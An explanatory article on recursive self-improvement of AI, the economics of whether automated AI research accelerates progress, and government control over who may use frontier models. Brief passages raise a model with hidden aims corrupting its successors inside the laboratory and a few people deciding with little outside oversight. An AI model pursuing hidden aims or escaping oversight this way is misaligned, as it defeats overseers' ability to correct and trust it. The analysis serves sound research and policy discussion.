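# Recursive self-improvement and government control of access to superintelligent AI

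## What are recursive self-improvement and government control of access?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Government control of access means that a state, and not only the company that made an AI model, decides who may use it, for what and with which safeguards. The idea of self-improving machines is about as old as the computer, while government control of access became a practical matter in June 2026. That month, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new models made by the American company Anthropic, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offered its new model only to customers the government had approved, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

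### How companies make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. At its core is a very long list of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The numbers start out random. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text and practice problems through the model and nudge the weights after each batch, so that the next outputs come out a little better. This takes a great many specialised chips and usually weeks or months. What the company has at the end is a file. Whoever holds that file and enough chips can run the model. Running a copy also takes far less computation than training did, so the same hardware can run a crowd of copies in parallel, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*

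AI models improve with better methods as well as more chips. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates the yearly growth in "effective compute" by multiplying three rates. Computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training computation is needed to reach a given level of capability, about threefold on a cautious estimate. The product is a little over eleven, which the report rounds down to ten. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of what methods alone contribute, estimating that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 over seven years. Of the three factors, AI systems can most directly improve algorithmic efficiency, because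 that takes code and experiments but no new factory.

Before releasing a finished model, a company usually has its own staff test it and use it in their work, a stage called internal deployment. When the company releases the model, it usually keeps the weights on machines it controls and sells access over the internet, so it can see requests, refuse them and close accounts. It can instead publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight and cannot be undone.

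### From self-designing machines to an artificial research staff

In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He said little about how this would happen, but the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with him on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Good argues that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The argument requires this step to repeat, with each machine building a successor that is better at building machines. *The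 Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) notes that Good left this repetition implicit.

Good was too confident in saying that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design a better one. That ability does not settle how much better the new machine would be, or how long the next step would take. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the work stalls because it needs something the machines cannot supply. Good also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen. Many quotations of his passage on the intelligence explosion leave out a condition. In the full sentence, which Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, Good wrote that the machine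 is the last invention people need ever make provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s, built on Good's argument by describing a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. He contrasted it with human culture, which has grown faster and faster while the brains producing it have stayed much the same. In a seed AI, each improvement would also improve the system making the improvements. Yudkowsky still expected this route to intelligence to take a lot of work. At first, the programmers would do nearly all of it, while the AI tuned small parts of itself. Success would then depend on whether one improvement made enough others possible to keep the process going.

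Recursive self-improvement is broader than the common picture of a program rewriting its own code. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) counted code as one of several places where improvement can happen, alongside hardware, learning and goals. Companies now have something closer to a research staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) describes how the work changed at one company. Until 2023 people wrote the code. Then they pasted in snippets from chatbots. From 2025 coding agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) edited whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents. The article gives no date for the stage at which agents build and train a model on their own.

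An AI system that does this work usually improves the next model rather than itself, by writing training code, running experiments or finding out why a run crashed. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that agents can now go from an idea to a written paper and make training more efficient, but the research process they follow stays fixed. One exception is AIDE², a research agent described in *ReSI* (2026), for which each accepted rewrite becomes the version that the next round edits. *ReSI* also cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who reserves the word "recursive" for cases where each new version is better at improving the versions after it. A model that helps build a successor that is better at building models meets this definition even if it never changes its own weights.

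Outsiders would have very few ways to control a program that rewrote itself on a desktop computer. A self-improvement loop that runs through a company is easier for a government to control because it needs chips, a training run, employees and someone's decision to put the new model to work, all of which the government can find.

### Four things that "self-improvement" can mean

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that year that "it is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic". These statements can both be true because the term has a narrow and a wide sense. Ord uses it about as broadly as possible,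 to include cases where people do anywhere from almost all of the work to none of it, and where gains range from explosive growth to petering out. The wide sense is more useful, as long as one distinguishes four different things within it.

AI systems can help with AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation of AI research is the share of this work that AI systems do themselves. It ranges from an AI that suggests hypotheses to a team of artificial researchers that does everything. The share can also differ greatly between parts of the work. By Anthropic's account, its model Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment in 2026, while large gaps remained in judging which goals were worth pursuing.

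Full automation is the far end of that scale. Cunningham and colleagues use "automatability" to mean that AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. A company might reach that point without fully automating its research, because the law requires it to employ people or because organisations change slowly.

Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. For example, a company's acceleration is self-sustaining if its rate of progress still rises as its models improve, even with its headcount and data centres frozen. Full automation does not guarantee this. Whether it happens depends largely on the returns to research effort, that is, how much algorithmic efficiency rises for each extra percent of accumulated research. These returns can fall, so the acceleration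 may not last. An intelligence explosion is a dramatic AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Some economists use the term more strictly, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Ord, who works through the mathematics of that case, is not sure that anybody in the field expects it to happen literally.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, a system more capable than large organisations of people, but they say even that system would not be omnipotent. The term refers to a level of ability, which AI could reach slowly. Genewein and colleagues give three routes besides recursive improvement: scaling up existing methods, a new kind of AI, and large collectives of agents. AI progress could also accelerate without producing superintelligence. Cunningham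 and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI rapidly gets better at the narrow task of optimising AI while improving much less at everything else.

So evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the next. A company whose AI writes most of its code has automated a good deal of its work, but it has not yet shown that AI progress will speed up further progress, and it has shown even less about how far that progress would go.

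### What "access" means

Access control, also called gating, covers the rules and technical means that determine who may use a model, for what and with which safeguards. A person can have access to a frontier model in at least four ways, which give them very different powers.

The deepest form of access is access to the model's weights. Someone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model unobserved, retrain it, remove its safeguards and copy it, and the developer cannot later revoke that ability.

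Employees and the research agents they run can then use the model internally before outsiders know it exists, including to build its successor. Laws about AI often take effect when a company offers a model to the public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that such requirements do not cover automated research inside the company.

A customer may also get a model without some of its safeguards, which include training that leads a model to refuse dangerous requests and separate filters that block them. In June 2026 Anthropic launched a single underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, with the safeguards on, and a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas. Neither group ever held the weights. This kind of arrangement, in which approved users receive a model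 or abilities of a model that the public does not, is usually called trusted access. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Fable 5.1 went on general sale in September, while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

The outermost layer is the ordinary service with its safeguards in place. A provider can deny people even this service based on their country, nationality or identity, and can do so within a few hours.

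A government can act on any of these layers, and it does not always need a law to do so. O'Brien reported that OpenAI limited its June release because the administration asked it to. A more formal tool is export control, a legal restriction on passing goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Such a rule can apply to a company's own engineers if they are foreign nationals, as well as to customers abroad. Legitimacy here means the right to make binding decisions, as distinct from the quality of those decisions. A government might choose suitable users and still lack the right to decide who gets access.

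### Why the two subjects meet

Suppose the public always gets a model six months after the company's staff do. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the staff's model will have about three times the effective compute of the public's. If the loop pushed growth to a hundredfold a year, it would have ten times as much, even though nobody had decided to lengthen the delay. These figures are only an illustration, because capability need not rise in step with effective compute, but it is hard to avoid the conclusion that a fixed delay matters more the faster the loop runs. Ord makes the same point about rivals, with a company a few months behind the leader falling further behind in ability. The point also applies to everyone else outside the leading company, including governments.

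In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton roughly measured this distance for Anthropic. He used a chart from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to compare the best model most employees could use each day with the best one on public sale. From late February to late September 2026, the gap averaged about 5 points on a capability index. Counting the period when Fable 5 was offline raises the average to 5.4, so withdrawing a public model widened the gap a little. This is one blogger's reading of one company's chart, and an average doesn't show whether the gap is growing.

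Some internal models may never be released. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies worry about internal models too dangerous to release. Such a model could still do research. As that work requires fewer human researchers, fewer people take part in decisions about it, and Chan and colleagues warn that a handful of people could end up making those decisions with little outside oversight.

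For this reason, some proposals restrict the developer's access rather than the public's. Amodei has suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the company to make the model available to the public during that period. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their research.

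Releasing a model to the public and using it inside the laboratory carry different dangers. A model that is very good at breaking into computer networks may be unfit for release and still do little harm among a few hundred closely watched engineers. But keeping a model inside the laboratory does not make it safe if it has hidden aims of its own. Ord notes that recursive self-improvement could give a single such system the chance to corrupt every system after it, and it would get that chance inside the laboratory.

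## When would AI that improves AI keep speeding up?

Each improvement in AI makes the AI systems that do research more productive, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement is harder to find. Progress keeps speeding up only while the added productivity outweighs the added difficulty. Economists have measured this balance in industries from farming to semiconductors and found that the difficulty grew faster, so companies needed more and more researchers to keep a steady pace. AI might turn out differently because AI systems can do the research that improves them.

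### The Jones equation with AI doing the research

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI by letting A stand for algorithmic efficiency and L for the amount of research labour:

rate of change of A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. In practice, researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and at λ = 0.6 doubling their number speeds up progress by only about 50%. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast the easy ideas run out. At β = 0.5, the percentage growth in A that a fixed staff can produce halves when A quadruples.

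With a fixed staff, the growth rate of A falls over time whenever β is above zero. If AI systems can do all of the research, the research staff, L, is the number of AI researchers the company's chips can run. Suppose that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many. L is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls even with research fully automated.

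Replacing L with A relies on an unstated assumption, because A concerns how efficiently models are trained, while the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently they run. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition for both kinds of efficiency. For training, they have to assume that efficiency gains are used to train a more capable model and that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, which they admit is questionable.

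Some numbers show how much depends on r. Take β = 0.5 and suppose that the first doubling of A takes six months.

| r | λ | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 7% longer | 11 months | no limit |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | the same | 6 months | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 7% shorter | 3 months | 7.5 years |
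| 1.9 | 0.95 | 27% shorter | 11 days | 22 months |

At r = 1.9 the doublings take 6 months, then 4.4, then 3.2, and the total never passes about 22 months, however many doublings are added. Taken literally, the equation makes A infinite by then. Ord treats such a date as a sign that something missing from the equation must take over beforehand. But as long as the equation holds, the pace will pass any given level before that date.

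If r is low, the equation has to hold over a much larger increase in A for progress to speed up substantially. At r = 1.2, A must rise ten-billion-fold before progress is ten times as fast as at the start, compared with about 170-fold at r = 1.9. Nobody knows whether a ten-billion-fold improvement is possible, so an r slightly above 1 might not produce much of an explosion.

Even if r is below 1, the switch to AI labour could bring a large jump in progress at the outset. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the new workforce from tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about half a million in runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided expert-level AI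 needs no more computing power than today's models. Frontier companies now employ thousands of people. If research labour rose a thousandfold overnight and nothing else got in the way, progress would be about 16 times as fast with λ = 0.4 before the speed-up began to fade.

### How large is r?

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill compare how fast efficiency improved in a field with how fast the research effort behind it grew. If efficiency doubles twice in the time it takes cumulative effort to double once, r is 2. The central estimates for three fields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are about 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, the only interval entirely above 1.

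Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. Defining a field narrowly leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas contributed, and defining it widely includes people who had little to do with the result. Ho and Whitfill call the data and assumptions in this debate "shakier than most people realize".

These estimates may also be too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips, because they come from years in which computation grew very quickly. Some methods, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring large gains only when there is plenty of computation. However, most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, and counting those would raise r.

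Chan and colleagues turn the estimates into a timetable. They average across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start. But this λ is odd, because economists normally cap it at 1. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same lengthens the 17 months to about 23. The timetable depends much more on r staying at its historical level while A grows several hundredfold.

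A newer calculation puts r closer to the borderline. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the Jones equation treats research labour as one quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year students could outdo the person who led the development of the first GPT models. He therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each unit of computation on the tasks it can do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

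Tadepalli estimates efficiency mainly from the fall in the computation needed to run a model that reaches a given score on a science test. This suits the argument better than the computation needed for training, because it determines how many AI researchers a company can run. He combines it with three estimates from training and finds that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of the leading companies grows roughly 2.4-fold. The resulting r is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The other central estimates he collects range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

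Tadepalli then drew all his uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and 49% of the draws produced an explosion. He warns against reading this as a probability, since the figure depends on the ranges he chose and on past data. The draws are more useful for showing which inputs drive the result. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together.

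### Would one more unit of capability be enough?

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general form of the condition, which applies even when people still do much of the research. A gain in efficiency affects later gains through two kinds of loop. One is direct, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The other runs through AI capabilities, because better methods produce a more capable model, which then helps with the research. The strength of each loop is the product of the elasticities along it, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by one percent. Progress speeds itself up if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. In the Jones equation with AI labour, which is a simple case, the direct loop contributes 1−β and the loop through AI labour contributes λ, so the total exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

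They quantify this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many tests of AI models. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. They also estimate from past models how the index rises with computation. With these figures, the acceleration sustains itself if one more point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the upgrade would have had to make Anthropic's research that much more productive to meet this threshold.

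The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value even further below 15%. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect each new point to raise productivity more than the last.

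The 15% threshold is also uncertain because it assumes that efficiency triples each year, which is one of several estimates in their own survey of the evidence. The highest estimate is tenfold. If efficiency grew tenfold each year while research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. But research effort may also be growing faster, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The finding that the loop fell short by mid-2026 is therefore reasonable on the middling estimates, but it could easily be wrong, mainly because the rate of efficiency progress is poorly known, an uncertainty that also dominates Tadepalli's simulation.

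### Chips for experiments

Suppose a company gained a million AI researchers and no new chips. The researchers could choose experiments more carefully or run smaller ones, but they would still need computation to test their ideas. Whether a shortage of computation would stop them depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily computation and research labour can replace each other, using the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computation became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so the companies should have shifted strongly towards it if substitution is easy. The strength of that shift is the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more AI researchers can make up for a fixed stock of chips. If it is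 below 1, a shortage of chips eventually limits research, however many AI researchers there are. In that case, an intelligence explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Their simplest model gives an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1. They then tried a model in which researchers need experiments close in size to a frontier training run, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The elasticity in that model is about zero, and extra researchers without extra experiments add nothing. Better algorithms don't help either, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the frontier run in the same proportion, so a fixed stock of chips still allows the same number of near-frontier experiments.

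Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they had to guess how much computation went to research. They assumed it was a third of training computation for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error wouldn't matter, but if the fraction changed over time, the result for frontier experiments could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to experiments, so the fraction is at best poorly known. The hopeful result also depends on how the price of computation is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold.

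AI progress can speed up a lot before a bottleneck limits it. Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case in which labour and computation complement each other only moderately. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. Davidson later accepted an argument that computation is unlikely to be an even tighter limit in this simple sense, because the ratio of researchers to computation has changed by orders of magnitude without either input halting progress. He thought the argument was weaker if researchers need near-frontier experiments, so the harder objection, that too little computation for those experiments would limit progress, still stands.

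AI researchers could avoid the harder version by getting better at predicting large results from small experiments, which people already do to some extent. They would have to keep improving as the models grow, because a fixed skill at extrapolation would not change the outcome. Companies could learn a lot by randomly giving some research teams extra staff and others extra chips, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute.

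### Data and the computation for training

AI models also learn from data, and the supply of human writing on the internet grows slowly. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 it will be too small to sustain even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, companies have got round the shortage by having models learn from their own successful attempts. AI research also suits this approach fairly well, because an agent can change a training program and quickly see whether it runs faster. But in biology, the feedback may have to come from slow and expensive laboratory work. A shortage of data may therefore do less to stop the loop than to limit what the resulting AI is good at.

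Some researchers believe that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from improvements in data. Some of those improvements would be hard to repeat, because a company can remove the bad text from its training data only once. But AI systems could probably keep designing new practice problems.

A shortage of computation for training may also limit the speedup. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only while there is enough training computation to use it. An automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could then invent excellent methods and gain very little from them. But they also suggest that companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because they kept getting more chips and looked for methods that would use them. A laboratory short of chips would have a reason to look for methods that work well at smaller scale.

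### Work that AI still cannot do

Suppose AI does nine tenths of research work and people must do the rest. If extra effort on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, moving everyone to the remaining tenth makes research at most ten times as fast. Tadepalli assumes that extra effort can partly make up for such shortages, and his central estimate of how much raises the ceiling to about 370 times the original pace. Both figures are ceilings rather than forecasts, because reaching them would take unlimited AI labour. A small human share of the work could limit research severely or very little, depending on how far effort on some tasks can make up for shortages on others, which no one has measured well.

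For the acceleration to last, the share of AI research done by people has to keep shrinking quickly enough. There is no complete public list of AI research tasks to track this with, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From this trend and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he infers that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. After removing the part of the trend that comes from more computation, he estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, with an interval of 0.6 to 8.2. A return above 1 is enough to sustain the acceleration.

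This calculation assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. That is reasonable for programming, but an experienced researcher may take only a few minutes to decide which of two projects is worth a month, and Anthropic still found Claude weak at that kind of judgement. If such short tasks remain hard to automate, the time horizon could keep rising while the share of work done by humans stops shrinking.

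Automation also does little if efficiency doesn't improve, because the company would be spreading the same chips over more tasks without increasing its total AI labour. In Tadepalli's simulation, efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of the draws.

### Growth spurts that stall

AI is likely to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others, which can produce a burst of progress that then runs out. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall by only half. Progress also runs out when a method is close to its natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

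Cunningham and colleagues point to a METR test from July 2026 that looks like this pattern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but made hardly any more progress after a few thousand dollars per run. METR estimated that each 1% of extra speed cost about $2,500 for human contributors, whose returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on a single task, so they are weak evidence about research as a whole. But they show how a loop could look strong for a while and then weaken with no change in the AI or the chips.

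A spurt could also restart if AI later learned to improve the part that was holding progress back. Outsiders might find it hard to tell whether a stall was permanent or temporary.

### Slower loops through hardware and revenue

The stock of chips has been held fixed so far in this section, but over several years it would grow, partly because of AI itself. A better model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and AI can also help to design the chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study these loops together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, growth becomes explosive if the loops between fields of research and the loop through the economy are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In one simulation, they fully automate software research and automate just 5% of research in other sectors, and growth becomes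 infinite within six years, which is a mathematical singularity. As with the finite sums above, the model has broken down by then. But the simulation also shows that a modest amount of automation elsewhere might be enough to make growth explosive if automating software research alone is not.

The loops most likely to last are also the slowest. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%. The figure is about 65% for better chip technology alone and about 80% for producing more chips. These are one research group's judgments, and the exact percentages are not based on measurement. The order makes sense, though, because building another chip factory requires money but no new ideas, so it is less affected by ideas getting harder to find. But a factory takes years to build, whereas a company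 can use an improved model in its own research almost at once.

The revenue loop is the most exposed to politics. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues expect that even minor obstacles to releasing models will slow growth in revenue, and therefore in computation. A government that limits who may buy a model would therefore weaken this loop even if it did not restrict the company's research.

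### Long training runs and the shape of an explosion

Training a frontier model can take three months or more. The Jones equation ignores this delay and assumes that every gain feeds back into research immediately. Ord instead models progress in separate rounds. In each round, the AI finds an improvement and the company builds it into a new model. The new model starts on the next improvement only after it has been built. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

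The delay matters a great deal once doublings get short. At r = 1.9 in the table, the tenth doubling takes 11 days. If every round needed a three-month training run, A could keep that pace only if each run produced about eight doublings, a gain of roughly 250-fold.

If rounds have a minimum length, only a finite number fit into any period, so A cannot become infinite by a fixed date, however large each step is. It can still grow faster than any exponential. For A to grow without limit before a fixed date, the rounds must shrink towards zero quickly enough that their total length stays finite. Ord illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI designs faster chips and so halves the time needed for the next design. The rounds take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. If the rounds instead took one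 year, then a half, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and A would not become infinite by any fixed date.

Companies can shorten the rounds in some ways, such as by training an existing model further instead of doing another long training run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that more efficient algorithms also make training runs and experiments quicker. Ord doubts that the rounds can keep getting shorter indefinitely. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes AI better, and the gains would probably run out if the model stayed the same. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

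In the course he finds plausible, growth is exponential at first, at a pace that human researchers set. As AI takes over the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds are about as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, but much steeper than before, and eventually levels off. It might level off at the limits of intelligence itself, or well before that because of the hardware, the type of algorithm or the data. The equation could therefore be a good description of the period when the growth rate is rising but a poor guide to what follows.

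This makes an explosion hard to recognise while it is happening. Suppose a measure of AI progress grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. An economist using the Jones equation would conclude that it was heading for infinity, but Ord shows that the same figures fit a curve that never reaches it. He argues that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on returns at levels that AI has not reached yet. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which are easier to observe than r.

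Progress could also be dangerously fast without an intelligence explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade would have without AI's help.

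## How much AI research do AI systems do now?

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's research agents ran for about three times as many hours as its researchers worked. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. It is much harder to tell how much this speeds up AI progress. The most thorough outside study found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

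### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports, based on a securities filing, that the share passed 90% in September. According to the filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

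These figures measure who wrote the code. If an engineer spent a morning deciding what a program should do and Claude then wrote it, Claude would still count as the author of every line.

Anthropic's estimate of who led the work comes closer to measuring research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, and they may judge AI work too generously. They also can't rate ideas that researchers have away from their computers. But a bias of the same size in both months would not explain such a steep rise, so the trend is more believable than the 26% figure.

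Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement by taking difficult moments from real research sessions and comparing the next step Claude would take with the one a human researcher took. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Such choices make up most of a day of research, but they are smaller decisions than which project to pursue.

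### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also acknowledged that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely (Fortune, 2026).

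By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday, the most quoted figure in the September report. Until June, the agents had run for fewer hours in total than the people worked. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures running time, not discoveries or productivity. An agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing useful still adds a full workday to the count.

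According to Long Yue's summary of the report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent computation a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI warned against attributing the increase entirely to the agents, because its computing capacity had also grown considerably.

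OpenAI sorted its researchers' requests to agents into six kinds of work, from deciding what to do to communicating the findings. Agent activity grew in all six between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure grew the most, by about 198,000 tokens per researcher per day. Technical help and review grew by about 159,000, and launching, monitoring and debugging runs by about 133,000. High-level planning, such as deciding whether to continue a project, remained a very small part of the agents' output. Token counts probably understate planning, since a decision to abandon a project takes few words, but OpenAI also reported that people still set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

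OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents could now independently complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). The heaviest users used up to $23,000 of agent computation a day.

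OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, which it thinks may become the new bottleneck. It also expects overall progress to lag behind growth in the amount of code it writes and the number of experiments it runs.

### From code and saved hours to research

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output need not have grown as much. But Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that if each line is as good and as concise as before, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done. For example, if code and all other work matter equally and can partly replace each other, eight times the code with the same amount of other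 work would yield √8, or about 2.8 times, the research. This is Kwa's own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

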